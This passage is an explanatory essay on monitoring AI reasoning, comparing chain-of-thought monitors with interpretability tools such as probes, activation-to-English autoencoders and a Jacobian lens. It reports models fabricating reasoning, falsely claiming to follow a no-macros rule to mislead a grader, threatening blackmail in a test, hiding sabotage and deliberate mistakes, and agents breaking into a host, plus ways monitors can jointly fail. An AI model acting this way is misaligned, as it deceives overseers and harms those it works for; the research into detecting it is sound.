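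Interpretability researchers could also use the text to decide where to look, although this too is a reconstruction. The largest Minerva model passed about 2.2 million numbers between its layers for each token, or 2.2 billion for 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If a 20-token sentence looks suspicious, researchers could start with the 43 million numbers for that sentence, 2% of the total. This doesn't help if the text contains no clue, for example because the model left its plan out.

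### How much a second check adds

Suppose developers have 1,000 examples of deceptive plans. A monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 20% of them, and a probe on the activations misses 30%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the plans, or 60. If the probe misses every plan that the text monitor misses, both miss 200 and the probe adds nothing. If their errors never overlap, they catch all 1,000 plans between them.

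Both monitors can miss the same plans just because some plans are harder to detect than others. Suppose 200 of the plans are very short, and the text monitor misses 160 of them while the probe misses 180. Of the other 800, the text monitor misses 40 and the probe misses 120, so the totals are the same as before. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both monitors miss 200 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 144 of the short plans and 800 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 6 of the others. The total is 150, or 15%, which is two and a half times the 6% the developers would expect from multiplying 20% by 30%.

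The developers can measure how much the probe adds by running it on the 200 plans that the text monitor missed. If the probe misses about 60 of them, the two monitors' errors look independent, but if it misses nearly all of them, the probe is redundant. The probe also raises false alarms of its own. If each monitor flags 1% of innocent answers and they flag different ones, people will have to review 2%, or about 20,000 a day for a service that produces a million answers a day.

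Developers could easily make the two monitors' errors coincide by accident. Labelled examples of deception are scarce, so they might have the text monitor label many transcripts and train the probe on those labels. The probe would then learn to treat the plans that the text monitor missed as innocent. If developers fix whatever either monitor finds, the remaining problems will also increasingly be ones that both miss. And if a model never considers that its project will harm people, as in Wentworth's objection, there is no such thought for either monitor to find.

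The two monitors may also tend to miss different plans. A simple intention that a model can act on without writing it down may be easy to detect in its activations. A long plan spread over hundreds of forward passes may be hard for a probe to recognise at any one token, but obvious to someone reading the text. If most plans resemble one of these two cases, the monitors together could miss fewer than 6%.

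### Comparing Claude's working with its internals

Lindsey and colleagues made some of the clearest comparisons between a model's explanations and its internals in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When Claude added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the 1, but its internal computation didn't work that way. Anthropic suggested that Claude had learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own internal methods for doing it. If so, Claude could give a false account without trying to deceive anyone.

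The researchers also examined reasoning that a model wrote before its answer. In one problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64 and wrote 0.8. The attribution graph contained features for the square root of 64 that led to this result, so the written step was faithful.

Another problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily calculate. It gave a value as though it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign that it had. They then tried a version in which the user claimed to have worked out the answer as 4. The problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5, so the cosine had to be about 0.8 for the user to be right, and the model wrote 0.8. The graph traced this value back to the user's 4. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a step that would produce it.

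The model wrote 0.8 both when it calculated the square root and when it invented the cosine, and the difference was visible in its internals. Someone who suspected that the user's suggested answer had influenced the model could have checked without examining the internals, by changing the suggested 4 to a 3 and seeing whether the cosine became 0.6. Planted-hint experiments work in much the same way. Interpretability adds an account of how the model produced the number on one particular run. The examples are too few and too carefully chosen to show how often attribution graphs would miss fabricated reasoning.

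### Translating activations into English

An attribution graph takes hours to interpret, but a newer method produces explanations that anyone can read immediately. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models to turn activations into English and back. Roger and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had independently proposed a similar design, the "Consistency Lens", in 2023. Roger, one of the main advocates of reading a model's text, had therefore also been looking for ways to read its activations.

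Both models in the pair start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the activation for one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, and writes several short paragraphs describing it. The second sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the first when the second recreates the activation accurately, so researchers don't need to know the correct description, which they usually can't find out.

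Let *h* be the original activation, *ĥ* the recreated one and *h̄* the average activation over many texts. The researchers score the pair by 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where E means the average. A pair that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The pairs for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers used the method to look for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make it behave differently than in real use. They ran 16 tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and translated the activations for 50 random tokens in each response into descriptions. They counted a response as aware if any description referred to a test. They also counted 2 of 50 real coding sessions as aware, and used this 4% as an approximate noise level. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven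 of those 10 the model never mentioned the possibility of a test in its text.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measurements changed as they should. The rate fell or stayed the same when they rewrote 11 tests to make them more realistic, and rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a pattern linked to testing.

The percentages are hard to interpret because a response counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description had a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, and these mistakes were independent, about 39% of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The low rate on coding sessions suggests that such mistakes are much rarer than that, but they may be more common on material that resembles an exam. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare tests or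 conditions.

The text was the better source in one test, where Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle will replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude's text raised the possibility that this was a test more often than its translated activations did. The activations were translated at 50 random tokens, which mostly missed the short passage where Claude wrote this, but even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test.

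Each method found evaluation awareness that the other missed, which is some evidence that their errors don't fully overlap. But nobody can calculate how many cases both missed without knowing which responses really involved evaluation awareness.

Other cases combine several kinds of evidence. In one, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum using a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The translated activations suggested that it had calculated 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude read the problem, and it outweighed the feature for 92 from the tool. The translations mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers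 concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy but had probably not planned to deceive.

In a more worrying example, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of shortcut in code, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. The translated activations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's own text contained no such reasoning.

### When the translation needs checking

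A translation of activations is also text from a language model, so it can be wrong in some of the same ways as a chain of thought. For a passage about Korean historical records, the method produced text naming a specific source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the input, which they could check. The claims an overseer wants, about what the model intends, are harder to check.

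The two networks could also develop a private code, since training rewards an accurate reconstruction whether or not people can understand the description. The researchers tested for this by rewording the descriptions, rearranging them and translating them into French, much as Lanham and colleagues had reworded chains of thought. The second network still recreated the activations almost as well, so the descriptions' ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. The researchers thought a private code would probably emerge with enough further training.

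A subtler problem arises if the first network infers more than the activation contains. Suppose a model writes a persuasive but false justification for choosing one job applicant. Its activations will represent that justification, because the model has to keep track of what it has written. A network describing them might fill in the rest of the argument and make the justification look like the real reason, so the translation would agree with the text even though both were wrong.

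*interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* describes this method as itself hard to interpret. Each half has a similar architecture to the model it describes, so researchers have used two networks they don't fully understand to explain a third. A simple probe is much less likely to produce a made-up explanation, but it can only detect what its developers trained it to detect.

Despite these weaknesses, the method did well in an experiment where the researchers knew what was wrong with the model. An earlier team had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study, which described 52 preferences that reward systems supposedly share. The model learned to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI investigator with access to the translated activations could discover the cause without seeing any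 of the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Translations from a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the underlying cause, so success depended partly on which layer was translated.

The method takes too much compute to use on everything a model writes. Each description has about 500 tokens, so describing the activations for 1,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 500,000 tokens. The researchers found it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An overseer could still use it to investigate a sample of answers or a suspicious passage. This is close to the reconstructed division of labour, in which the overseer uses the text to narrow down which internals to examine.

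### Words that a model represents but does not write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a simpler method to find concepts that a model represents and could put into words, even if it doesn't do so. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says at that token and later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to obtain a matrix *J* for each layer. Multiplying an activation by *J*, and then by the matrix *W* that the model uses to score possible tokens, gives a ranking of the words the activation makes more likely. (There is also a scaling step in between.)

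An activation might lead to a particular word on only one prompt, so the lens uses averaging to find activations that make the model more likely to use the word across many situations. The researchers call the resulting set of patterns the *J-space*.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detects it partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern was part of how the model got its answer.

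They also asked Claude to calculate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although Claude wrote only the sentence. Under the one-forward-pass division, interpretability would cover this kind of reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This gives some hope that overseers can monitor silent reasoning without explaining the whole network, because the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at a time.

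The lens also changed how Anthropic interpreted a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in a scenario similar to the one involving Kyle. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the prompt. When the researchers switched off these and related patterns, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Switching off the patterns could also have disrupted the model in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that Claude would threaten blackmail in a real situation.

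In another experiment, the researchers examined a model that their colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary requests, the model's output looked unremarkable, but the lens showed words including "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the response. The lens showed nothing similar in an unmodified model. Because the researchers knew about the bad intention in advance, this experiment is better evidence about the lens than cases where they had to infer the intention.

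Like the chain of thought, the lens may miss things that a model does automatically. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern with "French". Claude then described the passage as French, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue it. Continuing the passage therefore did not depend on the pattern. If training made a harmful habit equally automatic, it might appear in neither the chain of thought nor the J-space. The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the network.

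Training might make the two methods fail together too. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Switching off the patterns for these words largely undid the improvement, so they contributed to it. The experiment also shows that training a model on what it would say can change what the lens finds. If developers penalised suspicious text, they might remove suspicious words from both the chain of thought and the J-space without removing all of the bad behaviour. This is a conjecture, but developers could test it with a model they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

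Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, and Anthropic has released code that lets other researchers do the same. Most of the evidence about Claude still comes from Anthropic, because outsiders can't examine the weights.

### Potts's case for monitoring internal states

In July 2026, Christopher Potts attended a workshop on monitoring chains of thought and came away thinking that AI safety should depend on them less. He thought monitoring was useful, and possibly critical for the systems in use at the time. But developers had adopted chain of thought to make models more capable, and he expected capability to take priority over readability if the two conflicted.

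Some participants wanted models to put all their reasoning into text, and a few favoured banning designs that can reason at length without writing. Potts thought no model could put all its reasoning into text, because even one that writes out its reasoning performs a complicated computation in every forward pass. He asked what an overseer could do about a harmful computation that did not appear in the text. The overseer would have to examine the internals if the computation took place before the model started writing, but subtle patterns in the choice of tokens might still reveal it if it took place during writing.

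The participants knew about the experiments on misleading reasoning, but many were not very worried, because models at the time were poor at deliberately hiding things. Potts was surprised to hear this from people who expected AI to progress quickly. Less than two months later, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could usually hide deliberate mistakes when told to, so Potts seems to have been right to doubt that models would stay bad at hiding things.

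Participants also hoped to find training methods that would keep written reasoning honest. Potts replied that this would help only if the people training the model and the people monitoring it wanted the same thing. A company that buys a model from an untrustworthy developer can't rely on the developer to have trained it honestly. Even when everyone was cooperating, he would assume the text might be deceptive, because the training would never be perfect.

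Potts concluded that internal states would provide a more reliable and comprehensive picture. They are more comprehensive because they include the computations that produce the text, but they are more reliable for an overseer only if the tools for reading them are good enough. A probe that misses 30% of deceptive plans is worse than a text monitor that misses 20%, even though the activations contain information that the text does not. Potts acknowledged that an interpretability researcher might be expected to favour interpretability, and he had little confidence that the existing tools would be enough.

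The workshop took place the day before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Potts guessed that the agents' reasoning would contain a detailed record of what they had done. He thought researchers would have to radically rethink chain-of-thought monitoring if it didn't. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation's scorer worked. METR would have struggled to reach this conclusion without a fairly informative record, so Potts's guess was probably right. He also wanted to know whether a monitor could have used that record to stop the agents before they attacked.
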